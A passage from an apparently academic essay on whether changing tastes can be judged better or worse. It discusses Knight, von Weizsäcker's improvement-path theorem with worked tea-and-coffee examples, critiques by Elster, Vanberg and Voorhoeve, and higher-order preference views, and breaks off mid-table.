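Criticising values faces a difficulty that Knight himself calls "logically insuperable". We can only criticise an end by the standard of another end, which we have to take as given. Suppose the cyclist's sister tells him to care less about winning and more about his children. He can ask why family life should outrank racing. If she says that it will make him happier when he is old, she is taking happiness as given, and he can question that too. Wherever she stops, she is weighing one given end against another, which is what economists already do. So if criticism of values has to be scientific, it reduces to economics.

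Knight thinks people can judge wants the way they judge novels, without a rule for what makes one good. The only rule he allows is to "use good judgment", and he regards trying to make other rules as the worst of errors. But he considers it just as false that one opinion is as good as another. He also points out that we understand much that we cannot state literally. When Robert Burns compares his love to a red rose, readers know what he means, and they would not learn it from a botany textbook.

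Knight then quotes a test of goodness from the philosopher James Tufts, which he knows is circular. Something is good if "good persons on reflection approve and choose it", and the test for good persons is that "they choose and do the good". The philosopher R. B. Perry wrote in a review that he could only record his "blank amazement" at this.

Perry has a point, since someone with no idea which people or things were good could never get started. But few of us are in that position. Suppose a friend has recommended several books that Ann thought excellent. She will probably try the next one he suggests, and if she finds it poor, she may reread it or trust him a little less. By checking her judgements of books and friends against each other like this, she can improve them if they were roughly right to begin with, but if they were badly wrong, she may make them worse by trusting the wrong friends.

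### Markets that form the wants they serve

Knight applied these ideas to markets in *The Ethics of Competition* (1923; Spanish translation, *La ética de la competencia*, 2002). He starts by arguing that nobody can say how efficient an economy is without first deciding what its products are worth. He compares the economy to an engine. Energy is never lost, so every engine would be 100 percent efficient if all its output counted. An engineer can rank engines only after deciding that motion is useful and waste heat isn't.

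Economists usually let prices decide this. Knight objects that prices depend on demand, which depends on people's tastes and incomes, and that the economic system does a lot to form both. He calls this a vicious circle. Suppose one company has run a town's only cinema for twenty years and shown nothing but war films. Every seat is full, so the company is giving the audience what they want, but it has also had twenty years to teach them to want it, so the full seats aren't independent evidence that the cinema is good. Knight concludes that we should judge an economic system more by the wants and character it produces in people than by how efficiently it satisfies the wants they have at a given time. He doesn't argue for abolishing competition, because he thinks it may well be better than the available alternatives.

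Knight does not object to created wants as such, either. In a footnote, he anticipates Hayek's reply to Galbraith by nearly forty years, pointing out that education creates wants too. He thinks creating the right wants is more important than satisfying the ones people already have. His complaint about business is that firms have an interest in changing what people want, but not in whether the change is for the better, so they will presumably make whatever changes are easiest and cheapest. If it is easier to corrupt people's tastes than to improve them, firms will mostly corrupt them.

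Knight gives a reason to distrust one source of wants without distrusting them all, which Hayek's reply does not. The strength of that reason depends on whether tastes are easier to corrupt than to improve. Knight bases this claim on traditional moral teaching and his own impression of modern marketing, which is not much evidence. Some firms profit from improving people's tastes, such as wine merchants who hold tastings that make their customers harder to please.

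### Whether economists can count it as one more preference

An economist might say that she can count a wish for better wants like any other preference. If Ann pays 500 euros for a course that will teach her to love string quartets, then having that taste is worth at least 500 euros to her, and the economist can add it to everything else Ann values. The University of Richmond blog post *Knight on Authority and Leadership* (2020) interprets Knight in a way that fits this view well. On its reading, each of us wants to become better, "however we define that", and the many smokers who want to quit are an example.

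The smoker has a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have. It is easy to count because he can already say what would satisfy it. He wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Now suppose that Ann wants better taste in music, whatever that turns out to be, and leaves the choice of pieces to her teacher. Her 500 euros measure how much she hopes to gain, but she gains only if her new taste really is better. If the teacher hypnotised her into believing that her taste had improved, she would be pleased without having got what she paid for.

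So the economist can't tell whether Ann's wish has come true without knowing which tastes are better, which is the question she was hoping to avoid. Ann can't easily settle it either, because before the course she doesn't know the music, and afterwards she judges it by standards the course gave her. Economists can count the wish for better wants as a preference, but they still need something like Knight's criticism of values to tell whether anyone has satisfied it.

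Knight has a harder time showing that some wants are better than others. People might all be striving for an improvement that doesn't exist. He replies that it is intolerable to think of all effort and aspiration as a delusion. Since feeling enters into every belief, he argues, this is as good a reason for rejecting the idea as any we have for believing in the solid earth. The argument is weak, because a miser and a saint might both find it intolerable that their efforts are pointless, and we can't use that feeling to decide which of them is right.

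Elsewhere Knight describes the striving as a search, saying that we try "to find our real wants, more than to get what we want" (quoted in Econlib 2013). If Ann's real wants were there all along, the course only taught her something about herself, and one ranking describes her preferences both before and after it. Her case would then be as simple as Stigler and Becker hoped, but this reading is hard to reconcile with Knight's claim that wants grow by their nature.

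### Telling a refined taste from a manipulated one

The lack of rules is more worrying when somebody else is shaping a person's tastes. A sect leader might teach his followers to want his approval above everything. They would pass Tufts's test, because they endorse this want when they reflect on it and the people they consider good share it.

Knight's best defence is that art critics can give reasons without having rules. In *Tastes Can Be Disputed*, Beardsley argues that people who disagree about art can each offer reasons and question whether the other's are true and relevant, as they would when arguing about a court decision. If Ann has learned to love string quartets, she can tell a friend what to listen for, and the friend can listen for it. One of the leader's followers may have no reason for wanting his approval that would make sense to an outsider. How the follower came to want it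 also matters. If the leader supplied all the follower's reasons and kept him from hearing any others, the follower's endorsement of the want is poor evidence that it is good. These considerations don't amount to a rule, but they are enough to distinguish Ann's case from the follower's.

It helps less when the person has plenty to say, like a man who can talk for an hour about the stitching on a luxury handbag, or when the same influences have shaped the critics. In 1923 Knight judged the market by the ideals of modern Christendom, which he thought were uniform enough in one country at one time to serve as a standard. But he also thought the economic system shapes the surrounding culture, so those ideals may not be independent of the market. They also offer little guidance in a country where people disagree about them.

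In a later work, *Free Society*, Knight (1948) describes formal discussion as leading to an agreed conclusion or, if it fails, to compulsion or the break-up of the group. Open discussion makes it harder for one person to manipulate the group, although the whole group can still agree on something bad.

Knight's only rule was to use good judgement, so anyone who follows him also has to find people who have it. But in *Laissez Faire Pro and Con* (1967) Knight, who had spent a lifetime working in schools, wrote that they did not seem to him to be successful in developing it. A regulator who banned a firm's advertising campaign would still have to give the firm a better explanation than that he had used good judgement.

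### Whose wants Knight is describing

Knight claimed that unthinking people have a stronger sense of what they ought to want than educated people, who argue themselves into believing that there is no disputing about tastes. So although his examples include a king and Goethe's Faust, he was not describing only restless intellectuals. He also said that the man in the street despises people whose tastes are wrong, and that people will starve before they adopt the ordinary diet of another group.

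But these observations support a different claim, that people think some wants are better than others. A man who despises his neighbour's tastes evidently thinks so, and he probably counts his own tastes among the better ones. It doesn't follow that he is trying to improve them. Someone who would sooner starve than eat foreign food seems even less likely to be seeking new wants.

Knight's later remarks about ordinary motives make this problem worse. Fiorito and Vatiero's *Frank H. Knight on social values in economic consumption* publishes a 1931 paper in which he calls the values people find in consumption "almost entirely cultural". In a letter from the same year, he lists conformity, distinction, power and prestige among the things people really want when they buy goods. A man who buys an expensive suit to outrank his colleagues has no particular interest in wanting better things. Knight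 thought economists should study underlying wants like these, not the goods themselves, because the goods vary too much. This anticipates Stigler and Becker's "commodities", except that Knight thought society creates the wants.

In a 1944 paper, which Cafe Hayek (2026) quotes, Knight says that human nature is "clearly averse" to comparing ends rationally and that people "seize on particular aims". But he had not simply changed his mind, since Fiorito and Vatiero also find the striving for "better" wants in an encyclopedia entry he wrote in 1935.

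The best reply is to make a weaker claim, that people sometimes value a change in their own or their children's wants. Parents who had little schooling make their children practise the piano, partly in the hope that they will come to love it. People join a choir or a running club because they would like to be the sort of person who enjoys it. Neither requires much education. If the weaker claim is true, satisfying their present wants is not all that people value, and the 1922 conclusion needs no more than that. Knight's bolder claim, that better wants are the chief thing ordinary people want, is much less secure. He supports it mostly with anecdotes, and he says that the desire for a new want operates "in the background of consciousness", where it would be hard to check.

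## Defining improvement without ranking tastes

Knight thought that someone has to judge which wants are better. Von Weizsäcker tries to avoid that judgment by asking whether what a person consumes can get better while her tastes keep changing, leaving open whether her new tastes are better than her old ones. He judges each change in consumption by the tastes she has when it happens, then checks that the changes don't eventually bring her back to what she consumed at the start.

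Von Weizsäcker (1971), in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes*, worked this out for two goods. He says nobody took the idea further because many theorists believed the results would not hold for more than two. In 2005 he published a version for any number of goods.

### How tastes follow consumption

In the model, a person consumes a bundle *x*, which is a list of amounts of each good. Her past consumption leaves a record, *q*, which determines her present tastes. Her utility is U(*x*; *q*), where *x* is what she ranks and *q* is what makes her rank it as she does. The record changes over time according to

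d*q*/d*t* = Q*x* − α*q*.

The first term adds what she is consuming now, with Q setting how much each good contributes to each part of the record. The second term makes older consumption fade at a speed given by α. If she keeps consuming the same bundle, the record settles at Q*x*/α, and her tastes are then adapted to that bundle.

In the simplest case, the record has one entry per good and the equation becomes d*q*/d*t* = α(*x* − *q*), so each entry is an average of past consumption that gives more weight to recent weeks. Suppose Ann has drunk 10 cups of tea a week for years and now drinks 5. If α is 0.7 per year, her record for tea falls from 10 to about 7.5 after one year and 6.2 after two. Her tastes depend only on her record, so growing older doesn't affect them, and an advertisement does only if it changes what she consumes.

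Let Ann's utility be

U = *w* ln(tea) + (1 − *w*) ln(coffee), with *w* = 0.5 + 0.1 log₂(past tea / past coffee).

The weight on tea, *w*, is 0.6 if she is used to twice as much tea as coffee and 0.4 if she is used to twice as much coffee as tea. (The formula breaks down for extreme mixes, so suppose that she never drinks more than eight times as much of one as of the other.)

### Judging each change by present tastes

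Ann's utility number can change because she drinks something different or because her tastes have changed. Counting the second kind of change as a gain or loss would repeat Yaari's mistake. Von Weizsäcker counts only the first. He calls a moment an improvement point if what the person is consuming is at least as good, by her tastes at that moment, as what she consumed just before. On an improvement path, every moment is an improvement point, and the path ends with a jump, however small, to something she strictly prefers.

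This definition compares the present with the past but never with the future. To see why, suppose Ann spends a fixed 15 euros a week on tea and coffee. Tea used to cost 90 cents and coffee 1.20 euros, and she had settled on 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee. Then both prices become one euro. She could still afford her old bundle, but by her present tastes 9 cups of tea and 6 of coffee would be better, so she switches. Drinking less tea weakens her taste for it, so she moves to 8.4 and 6.6, then to 8.0 and 7.0, and eventually settles at 7.5 of each.

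When she chooses 8.4 and 6.6, that is the best she can buy by the tastes she has then. By those tastes, it is therefore better than both what she had before and what she will have next. If a change had to be better by both her earlier and her later tastes, her adjustment to the new prices could not count as an improvement, even though she chose every part of it. Von Weizsäcker also argues that when a person decides, the past is settled, while the future is open and uncertain.

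The example assumes that Ann's tastes adapt fully to each bundle before she changes it again. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) calls this the "class-room model". He shows that, under his assumptions, a person can reach the same bundles in this model as when her tastes change continuously.

To connect this to welfare, von Weizsäcker adds the Improvement Axiom. Under this axiom, a person whose tastes are adapted to her starting bundle prefers following an improvement path to consuming that bundle for ever, even though she knows her tastes will change along the way. The 2013 paper adds the condition that she expects such paths never to bring her back to where she began. Only in this axiom does von Weizsäcker compare lives lived with different tastes. He avoids anything stronger, such as a fixed ranking of the tastes themselves, because he thinks that would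 bring back the fixed preferences he is trying to escape.

### Five assumptions

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. At any prices and with any tastes, exactly one affordable bundle is best for her. (There is also a technical condition on which bundles she might choose at some prices.)
2. More of every good is always better, whatever her tastes.
3. If prices and her budget stay the same, her consumption settles on a single bundle, which doesn't depend on the tastes she started with.
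4. A small change in the bundles or in her tastes doesn't reverse a strict preference.
5. An improvement path that starts with tastes adapted to a bundle never returns to that bundle.

The third assumption is demanding because it rules out cases where two people have the same income, face the same prices and differ only in their early habits, yet one eats steak for life and the other remains a vegetarian. Von Weizsäcker discusses such cases in the 2013 paper and expects that people would often get stuck with a bundle that is better than any similar one but not the best available.

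The fifth assumption matters most, and reversing the sign in Ann's formula shows why he needs it. The formula becomes *w* = 0.5 − 0.1 log₂(past tea / past coffee), so she tires of whatever she is used to. With 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee, her weight on tea is now 0.4. A trader offers her 4.75 cups of tea and 9.5 of coffee, which are her old amounts swapped and cut by 5 percent. By her present tastes this is a gain of about 9 percent, so she accepts. Once she is used to the new bundle she wants more tea, and the trader offers to swap the amounts again for another 5 percent cut. After ten trades she has about 6 cups of tea and 3 of coffee, about 40 percent less than she started with, although each trade was a gain by the tastes she had when she made it.

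She is now worse off by any tastes she could have, since she has less of everything. So it isn't enough to check each step separately. (This doesn't mean that a taste for variety is a problem. Von Weizsäcker points out that someone who alternates between meat and fish has a perfectly steady diet if we measure it over a longer period.)

In the 2005 paper, he assumes that improvement paths are never circular and calls tastes with this property adaptive. The 2013 paper instead defines adaptive tastes by comparing two bundles at a time. If someone used to bundle A prefers B, she must still prefer B to A once she is used to B. This condition is much easier to check, and he proves that it rules out circles given the second and fourth assumptions and some conditions on how the rankings for different tastes are related. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), von Weizsäcker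 summarises the result by saying that improvement paths avoid circles if and only if tastes are adaptive.

The extra conditions matter. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with only three bundles:

| She is used to | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

Her tastes are adaptive when any two of these bundles are compared, yet she will willingly go from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. Amounts of tea and coffee can vary smoothly, which helps to prevent such circles. Careers can't vary in this way, so the theorem doesn't cover Paul's choice between art and banking.

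The result can fail even when goods vary smoothly. Pollak's *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* gives a counterexample to a conjecture in the 1971 paper that long-run choices would always follow from a single utility function. It shows that, when habits take a simple linear form, such a function exists only if the long-run choices could have come from short-run tastes in which each good contributes to utility separately. Otherwise, at least one of the five assumptions must be false.

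### The theorem

Von Weizsäcker proves two things from the five assumptions. The first is that long-run demand is consistent, meaning that the bundles a person settles on at different prices never form a circle. She won't settle on B when she could afford A, on C when she could afford B, and on A when she could afford C. The second is that there is a function V, which depends only on the bundle and not on her tastes, such that

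V(*x*) > V(*y*) exactly when an improvement path leads from *y* to *x*,

starting with tastes adapted to *y*. The bundle she settles on at given prices is also the affordable one with the highest V, so V looks just like the utility function of someone whose tastes never change.

If Ann would settle on bundle B at prices where she could afford A, an improvement path leads from A to B. The proof is roughly as follows. Ann starts at A and faces those prices, but with a tiny part of her budget held back. She switches to something she prefers to A, and her consumption then drifts as her tastes adapt. None of these changes is a loss, because she always buys what she currently likes best among the bundles she can afford. When she has nearly settled, she gets the rest of her budget and jumps to B, which is a strict gain.

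If her long-run choices formed a circle, we could join these paths end to end and bring her back to where she started, which the fifth assumption forbids. So there are no circles, and by a standard result in economics, choices without circles are those of someone maximising a utility function. That function is V. If V ranks B above A, a chain of such choices leads from A to B, and so does an improvement path. If V ranked B below A and a path still led from A to B, there would also be a path back, and the two would form a circle. (An argument from continuity deals with ties.)

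The five assumptions in this proof establish which bundles a person can reach by steps she accepts. The proof does not use the Improvement Axiom, which von Weizsäcker needs to say that reaching those bundles is good for her.

For Ann, there is a shorter proof, similar to one that von Weizsäcker gives for cases where utility numbers are comparable. Write *m* for ln(tea/coffee) in what she drinks now and *h* for the same quantity in what she is used to. Subtract 0.072*h*² from her utility. This changes none of her choices, because *h* is already fixed when she chooses. Her rescaled utility is then

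½ ln(tea × coffee) + 0.072*m*² − 0.072(*m* − *h*)².

The first two terms depend only on what she drinks, and together they are V. The last term is a penalty for drinking a mix she isn't used to. Every change she accepts raises the rescaled number, which rises further as she gets used to the new mix and the penalty shrinks. She began with no penalty, so the number started at V for her first bundle. If she returned to that bundle, the number could be no higher than at the start. An improvement path must raise the number, so it can't lead her back to that bundle. The rescaled number is only a device for the proof and doesn't measure how happy she is.

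### Rejecting a jump and accepting the steps

Suppose that Ann, with her original adaptive tastes, is used to 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee. Someone offers to swap the amounts, giving her 5 cups of tea and 10 of coffee. She refuses because tea has a weight of 0.6 in her tastes. She would accept the swap in a single jump only if the new bundle were about 15 percent larger, with 5.75 cups of tea and 11.5 of coffee. An offer of 5.25 and 10.5 is far too small, because by her present tastes it is as bad as losing about 9 percent of both her current tea and coffee.

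But she can reach the same 5.25 and 10.5 in three steps:

| Tea | Coffee | Weight on tea once she is used to it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 8.32 | 6.60 | 0.53 |
| 6.71 | 8.46 | 0.47 |
| 5.25 | 10.50 | 0.40 |

Each row is slightly better than the one above it by the tastes Ann has when she makes the change. The more steps there are, the smaller the increase she needs. With one step, the coffee-heavy bundle has to be 15 percent larger than 5 and 10. With two steps it has to be 7 percent larger, with three 4.7 percent and with ten 1.4 percent. With enough steps, any increase is sufficient, however small.

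Von Weizsäcker generalizes this in a corollary. If a person currently prefers a bundle to the one she is used to, V ranks it higher too, but V can also rank a bundle higher when she currently prefers the one she is used to. One consequence is that long-run demand responds more strongly to prices than short-run demand. When coffee became as cheap as tea, Ann's ratio of tea to coffee fell from 2 to 1.5 immediately and eventually to 1. By her original tastes, the 7.5 cups of each that she settled on are about 1 percent worse than the 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee she could have kept drinking.

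V also answers the question that the both-tastes test leaves open. The table compares four coffee-heavy bundles with Ann's 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee:

| Tea and coffee | By her tea tastes | By the coffee tastes she would acquire | By V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| 4.75 and 9.5 | Worse | Better | Worse |
| 5.25 and 10.5 | Worse | Better | Better |
| 6 and 12 | Better | Better | Better |

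In the middle two rows, each set of tastes favours its own way of life, as Paul's do. V still gives a result in those rows, and its result never contradicts the two sets of tastes when they agree.

The theorem's main attraction for policy is that, according to von Weizsäcker, economists could keep doing cost-benefit analysis much as before, as long as they used long-run demand. He also extends the theorem to people who influence one another's tastes. The Improvement Axiom is then harder to accept, because each person has to prefer a small improvement of her own even if her neighbour's is much larger. He says this amounts to assuming that nobody is envious.

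### Gradual change and gradual manipulation

The theorem holds regardless of who arranges the steps. Ann might move from tea to coffee by herself, or a coffee company might plan the steps and present them to her as special offers. With a hundred offers, the company would have to give her only about 0.14 percent more to drink than if it had swapped the amounts of tea and coffee in her bundle. She would accept every offer and end up with a bundle that she would have refused at the start.

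The trader could take 40 percent of her drinks because she tired of whatever she had. If her tastes are instead adaptive in von Weizsäcker's sense, nobody who needs her agreement at every step can leave her with a bundle that V ranks below her first one. This limits how much a manipulator can take from her, but he can still change her taste in drinks.

The theorem ranks consumption, not tastes. V gives 10 cups of tea and 5 of coffee the same value as 5 of tea and 10 of coffee, so no improvement path leads from either bundle to the other. This doesn't mean that tea drinkers and coffee drinkers are equally well off, or that their tastes are equally good. Ann may want to remain a tea drinker because her grandmother taught her to make it, but the model leaves out that wish because it includes only her ranking of cups. The omission hardly matters for tea and coffee, but the arithmetic would be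 the same for hours spent reading novels and hours spent watching gossip videos, and many people would care a great deal which way they were being led.

Von Weizsäcker is optimistic about "preference entrepreneurs", who change others' tastes by introducing new products that most people would have voted against but are glad of once they have them. He thinks such entrepreneurs are a strength of market economies, because a majority with adaptive tastes would tend to vote for the status quo. But people's later approval is weak evidence of improvement. If someone forces Ann to live on 4.75 cups of tea and 9.5 of coffee, she will come to prefer this to her old bundle, although it ranks lower on V and no series of steps she accepted would have taken her there. By von Weizsäcker's own standard, an entrepreneur would also have to show that people could have reached the new product by steps they accepted.

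In his later work *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, von Weizsäcker (2017) treats legitimacy as a requirement for how people influence one another's preferences. This requirement does not follow from V. He also argues that a market economy needs deliberative democracy for its own legitimacy.

### Elster's objections

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster uses "adaptive preferences" for wants that have shrunk to fit what is available, like those of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He gives two reasons why simply satisfying such wants can't be right. If people adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever we did, so the aim would give us no guidance. And in any case, it seems wrong to make satisfying such wants the goal.

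The first objection has less force against V than against the view that people are well off if they have what they now want. However used Ann is to her bundle, she would still prefer more of both drinks, and V ranks the larger bundle higher. But von Weizsäcker gets this result partly because his assumptions exclude the hardest cases. The second rules out anyone who has learned to want nothing, and the third rules out some very strong habits. If the 0.1 in Ann's formula were 0.2, for example, equal prices would no longer lead her to equal amounts of tea and coffee. She would drift towards drinking only the one she had started with slightly more of.

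As for the second objection, V doesn't depend only on the wants a person has now. Suppose a woman who grew up without schooling says she doesn't want any. She might accept one evening class, then like it enough to take two, and so on until she had an education she would have refused at the start. V could then rank the educated life above her present one. But by the same reasoning, if another woman agreed to give up her studies one class at a time, for slightly more pay at each step, V would rank her final position higher too. Elster would want to know whether deprivation had formed the wants that count at each step, but von Weizsäcker's model has no way to take that into account.

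### Vanberg's criticism

Christoph Vanberg, in *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, doubts the Improvement Axiom. He finds it plausible when someone learns to enjoy playing the piano, but much less so for alcohol and tobacco. A teenager might prefer each cigarette to going without, yet refuse to start if she saw the whole path from the first cigarette to a packet a day. A defender could reply that health is one of the goods in her bundle, so the path stops being an improvement once her health declines. That helps if she minds the damage to her lungs, but if she just doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes, the axiom is false for her however the goods are listed.

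Vanberg's second point is that V doesn't follow from the axiom alone. The axiom is about preferences between paths, whereas V ranks single bundles. To derive V, von Weizsäcker must also assume that the end of a path someone prefers is better for her than its beginning, even if she disagrees at the beginning. He never states this assumption, and it isn't obvious. A man may prefer a career that takes him through five jobs to one spent entirely in the first, because he likes learning new things, without thinking that the fifth job would have been better for him from the start.

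A government might use a ranking of bundles to overrule people. If V ranks 5.25 cups of tea and 10.5 of coffee above Ann's present bundle, she seems to be wrong about her own interests when she refuses the jump, and an official could force it on her for her own good. Vanberg compares this to a parent who makes a child play the piano. Forcing her fits badly with von Weizsäcker's aim of defending a free society, in which he holds that a person's choice is legitimate simply because it is hers. Vanberg adds that anyone who believes this doesn't need V, because letting people choose would be enough, whether or not their tastes are adaptive.

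One way to avoid this conclusion is to use V only to defend changes that people have actually made by steps they accepted. Nobody could then use V to justify force. But economists would need some other standard to judge many reforms that come all at once, such as a new railway or a new school system.

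## Letting a person's higher-order preferences decide

Von Weizsäcker's function V leaves out Ann's wish to remain a tea drinker. Some philosophers and economists think such wishes should decide the matter. On their view, a change of wants is an improvement if the person, on reflection, prefers having the new wants to having the old ones.

The view works best for the smoker who wants not to want cigarettes. His current cravings favour a life with cigarettes, and the tastes he would have after quitting favour a life without them, so the both-tastes test gives no answer. But his higher-order preference is to be free of the craving, and he will still have that preference once he has quit, so quitting is an improvement.

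Suppose Ann finds Bartók's string quartets ugly but wishes she liked them. If a course teaches her to love them, she ends up with the taste she wanted. But her wish is less informed than the smoker's, because he remembers life before cigarettes, while she is relying on friends who tell her the quartets are worth the effort. So anyone who lets higher-order preferences decide has to say whether her wish counts as it is or only if she would keep it after learning more, and whether to ask her before or after the course.

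### Whose judgement, and with what information

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person*, distinguished a first-order desire, such as a desire to smoke, from a second-order desire, which is a desire to have some first-order desire. He was most interested in second-order volitions, where a person wants a particular desire to be the one she acts on. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. *Frankfurt's Theory* describes his example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that she can understand it, but does not want to take the drug. If she acquired the craving, she would have a desire she wanted, but giving in to it would be no improvement.

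In Frankfurt's version, the person herself is the judge, using whatever information she has at the time. However, he was explaining what it is to be a person with free will, not proposing a measure of welfare. A teenager who wants to crave cigarettes because his friends do has a second-order volition, and Frankfurt's definitions include no reason to discount it. The view also doesn't settle the question for a "wanton", which Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines as someone who doesn't care what desires move her. Small children may all be wantons, and other people shape their wants more than they shape anyone else's.

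Amartya Sen proposed in *Rational Fools* (1977) that a person can rank whole preference rankings, which allows for degrees of improvement. Suppose a man likes meat best, then fish, then beans. He would most like to have the reverse ranking, and failing that, to like fish best. If he comes to like fish best, his tastes have improved, although they aren't the ones he most wanted. Sen used the idea mainly to accommodate morality, so the man may rank the bean-lover's tastes highest because they spare animals. In that case, tastes that are better by his own standard may not make him better off.

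John Stuart Mill held in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that if all or almost all people who have experienced two pleasures prefer one of them, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. By this test, Ann should ask people who know both Bartók and the songs she likes now.

Other philosophers and economists ask what a person would want if she were better informed. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi gave weight to the preferences someone would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. Richard Brandt asked in 1979 which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the facts. A craving for cigarettes that survived such exposure to the facts about lung disease would pass Brandt's test, even if the smoker hated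 the craving.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual, less informed self to want. A version of Ann who already understood Bartók would have no use for a course on him, but she might well want the actual Ann to take one.

| Version | Whose judgement counts | When | What the judge must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires | The person's own | While she has the desires | Only what she already knows |
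| Rankings of rankings | The person's own | When she compares them | Enough to compare whole sets of tastes |
| Experienced judges | That of most people who know both | After trying both | What each pleasure is like |
| Informed preferences | That of an idealised version of her | After full reflection | All the relevant facts |

The informed version solves the problem of the teenager, who would probably stop wanting to crave cigarettes if he knew what craving them was like. But somebody has to choose the conditions for good reflection. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that requirements such as full information and freedom from pressure are themselves preferences about preferences. For example, a painter might trust only the decisions she makes when excited. If we ask what she would want when calm, we favour her more cautious preferences. If we let her choose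 the mood, we use her higher-order preferences to set the standard that was supposed to correct them.

### Judges who have lost a taste

Mill's test requires judges who can still enjoy both pleasures. Suppose Ann has spent ten years listening to string quartets, and the pop songs she loved at twenty now seem crude to her. She has experienced both and says that quartets are better. But she can no longer enjoy the songs, only remember enjoying them, so she does not meet Mill's requirement.

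Mill saw half of this problem. He thought people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have usually lost the ability to enjoy the higher ones, through hard work, bad company or lack of practice, so their choice is weak evidence of which pleasures are better. But if losing a taste disqualifies the former music student who now watches only game shows, it also disqualifies Ann.

We could instead ask only people who have kept both tastes, such as a cellist who also plays in a pop band. Many people have kept both tastes in music, because learning to like one kind often leaves the other taste intact. The test is most useful when a person gains a taste without losing one, and much less useful for Paul, the artist who could become a banker. As a banker, he would see no value in art. Someone who works in finance and still loves painting isn't living that life, so Paul can learn little about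 his own career from her opinion of hers.

Giving Paul more facts doesn't solve this problem. He could learn what bankers earn, how they spend their days and how satisfied they say they are. But he might have to become indifferent to art to know vividly what that indifference is like, and then he would have trouble remembering vividly what he used to see in art. If he kept his artist's tastes and learned about the banker only by description, he would still be weighing those facts as an artist.

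### Voorhoeve's argument

Voorhoeve argues that even perfect information would not be enough. His target is Richard Arneson, who proposed measuring welfare by the preferences a person would have for herself after ideal deliberation. Arneson calls the good, on this view, "an empty basket" that each person fills by her own evaluations, so that the state need not take sides. Voorhoeve's reply goes roughly like this:

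1. A public measure of welfare should follow each person's own view of her good as far as it reasonably can, without treating any one view of the good life as superior.
2. People care which preferences they have, and not only whether they satisfy them.
3. So a measure based on preferences should count these higher-order preferences too.
4. Higher-order preferences can change, even in someone who is well informed, thinks clearly and is under no pressure.
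5. When they change, the measure must use the earlier ones, the later ones or some compromise.
6. Either choice sets aside one of the person's own views of her good, and a compromise partly sets aside both.
7. So no such measure fully respects everyone's view of her own good, and the main reason for preferring it to other measures is gone.

Voorhoeve supports the second premise with the examples of love, friendship and commitment to a cause. Someone who cares about ending world poverty wants poverty to end, but she also wants to go on caring about ending it. If she would happily swap this concern for one that was easier to satisfy, we would doubt that she was committed to it.

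To state the third premise precisely, Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's outlook stays fixed, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and an outlook. Two gourmands who rank every dish identically have the same limited preferences about food. But if only one of them would gladly exchange his love of food for a love of music, their extended preferences differ. Voorhoeve notes that Brandt had also argued that changing preferences undermine the preference-satisfaction view, but without this distinction. Voorhoeve thinks the distinction is crucial because a change in limited preferences alone does not undermine the measure. The change can still be evaluated by a stable extended preference, as in the smoker's case.

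Paul's extended preferences also change. Voorhoeve imagines that Paul, now a banker, gets a chance to change back. Doing so would be a gain according to his earlier extended preferences but a loss according to his present ones. An official who always used the earlier preferences would have to regard Paul's refusal as a mistake, even if he were content as a banker.

The argument rests mainly on the fourth and fifth premises, and one might object that Voorhoeve leaves out a possible tie-breaker. He assumes that neither the artist nor the banker sees this change as good or bad in itself, but many people do care about that. Paul might want to hold whatever values he comes to through honest experience. If he wanted this both before and after business school, that would favour letting the change stand. But he might equally want to be loyal to his first ambitions, and lose that wish when he loses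 the ambitions. Then we would need a further preference to choose between loyalty and openness, and it could change too.

Voorhoeve claims only that every measure based on preferences has serious drawbacks, so one of them might still be good enough for people whose outlook changes little.

### A model of people who choose their outlook

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model a person who chooses her own "worldview", which determines how much she values each experience. In every period she picks an action and also the worldview she will have in the next period, which can be a mixture of several. Changing it costs nothing, but she can't bind her later selves. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, sets out how she scores each future period, before discounting it for delay:

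(1 − λ) × (its value by the worldview she will have then) + λ × (its value by the worldview she has now).

A low λ means high "mindset flexibility". Someone with λ near 0 cares mostly about how much she will enjoy her future life, while someone with λ near 1 judges that life almost entirely by her present outlook.

We can put Voorhoeve's numbers for Paul into this formula if we treat them as lying on one scale. By his artist's tastes, the artist's life gets 0.8 and the banker's 0.3, and by a banker's tastes, the banker's life gets 1. If λ is 0.2, becoming a banker scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86, which is more than the 0.8 for staying an artist, so Paul goes to business school. If λ is 0.5, it scores only 0.65 and he stays an artist. Suppose a banker would give the artist's life 0.1. Then, once Paul is a banker, he never wants to change back, whatever his λ. So a flexible Paul, with λ below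 about 0.29, prefers the banker's outlook both before and after the change, and the view we are considering has an answer. A less flexible Paul prefers whichever outlook he already has.

These results depend on the scale. If we subtracted 0.3 from all the banker's values, a banker would make the same choices between jobs, but the artist would no longer become a banker at any λ. Liu says that the size of the numbers under different worldviews is an assumption of the model. In Broome's example, no choice could reveal the right scale, but here the scale affects which outlook people choose, so in principle we could learn something about it by watching them. However, we would learn how strongly the prospect of a banker's satisfaction attracts Paul, which needn't match how well off the banker is.

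The choice can also come in stages. Take a lawyer with these values:

| | Long hours | Part-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious outlook | 6 | −1 |
| Easygoing outlook | 8 | 10 |

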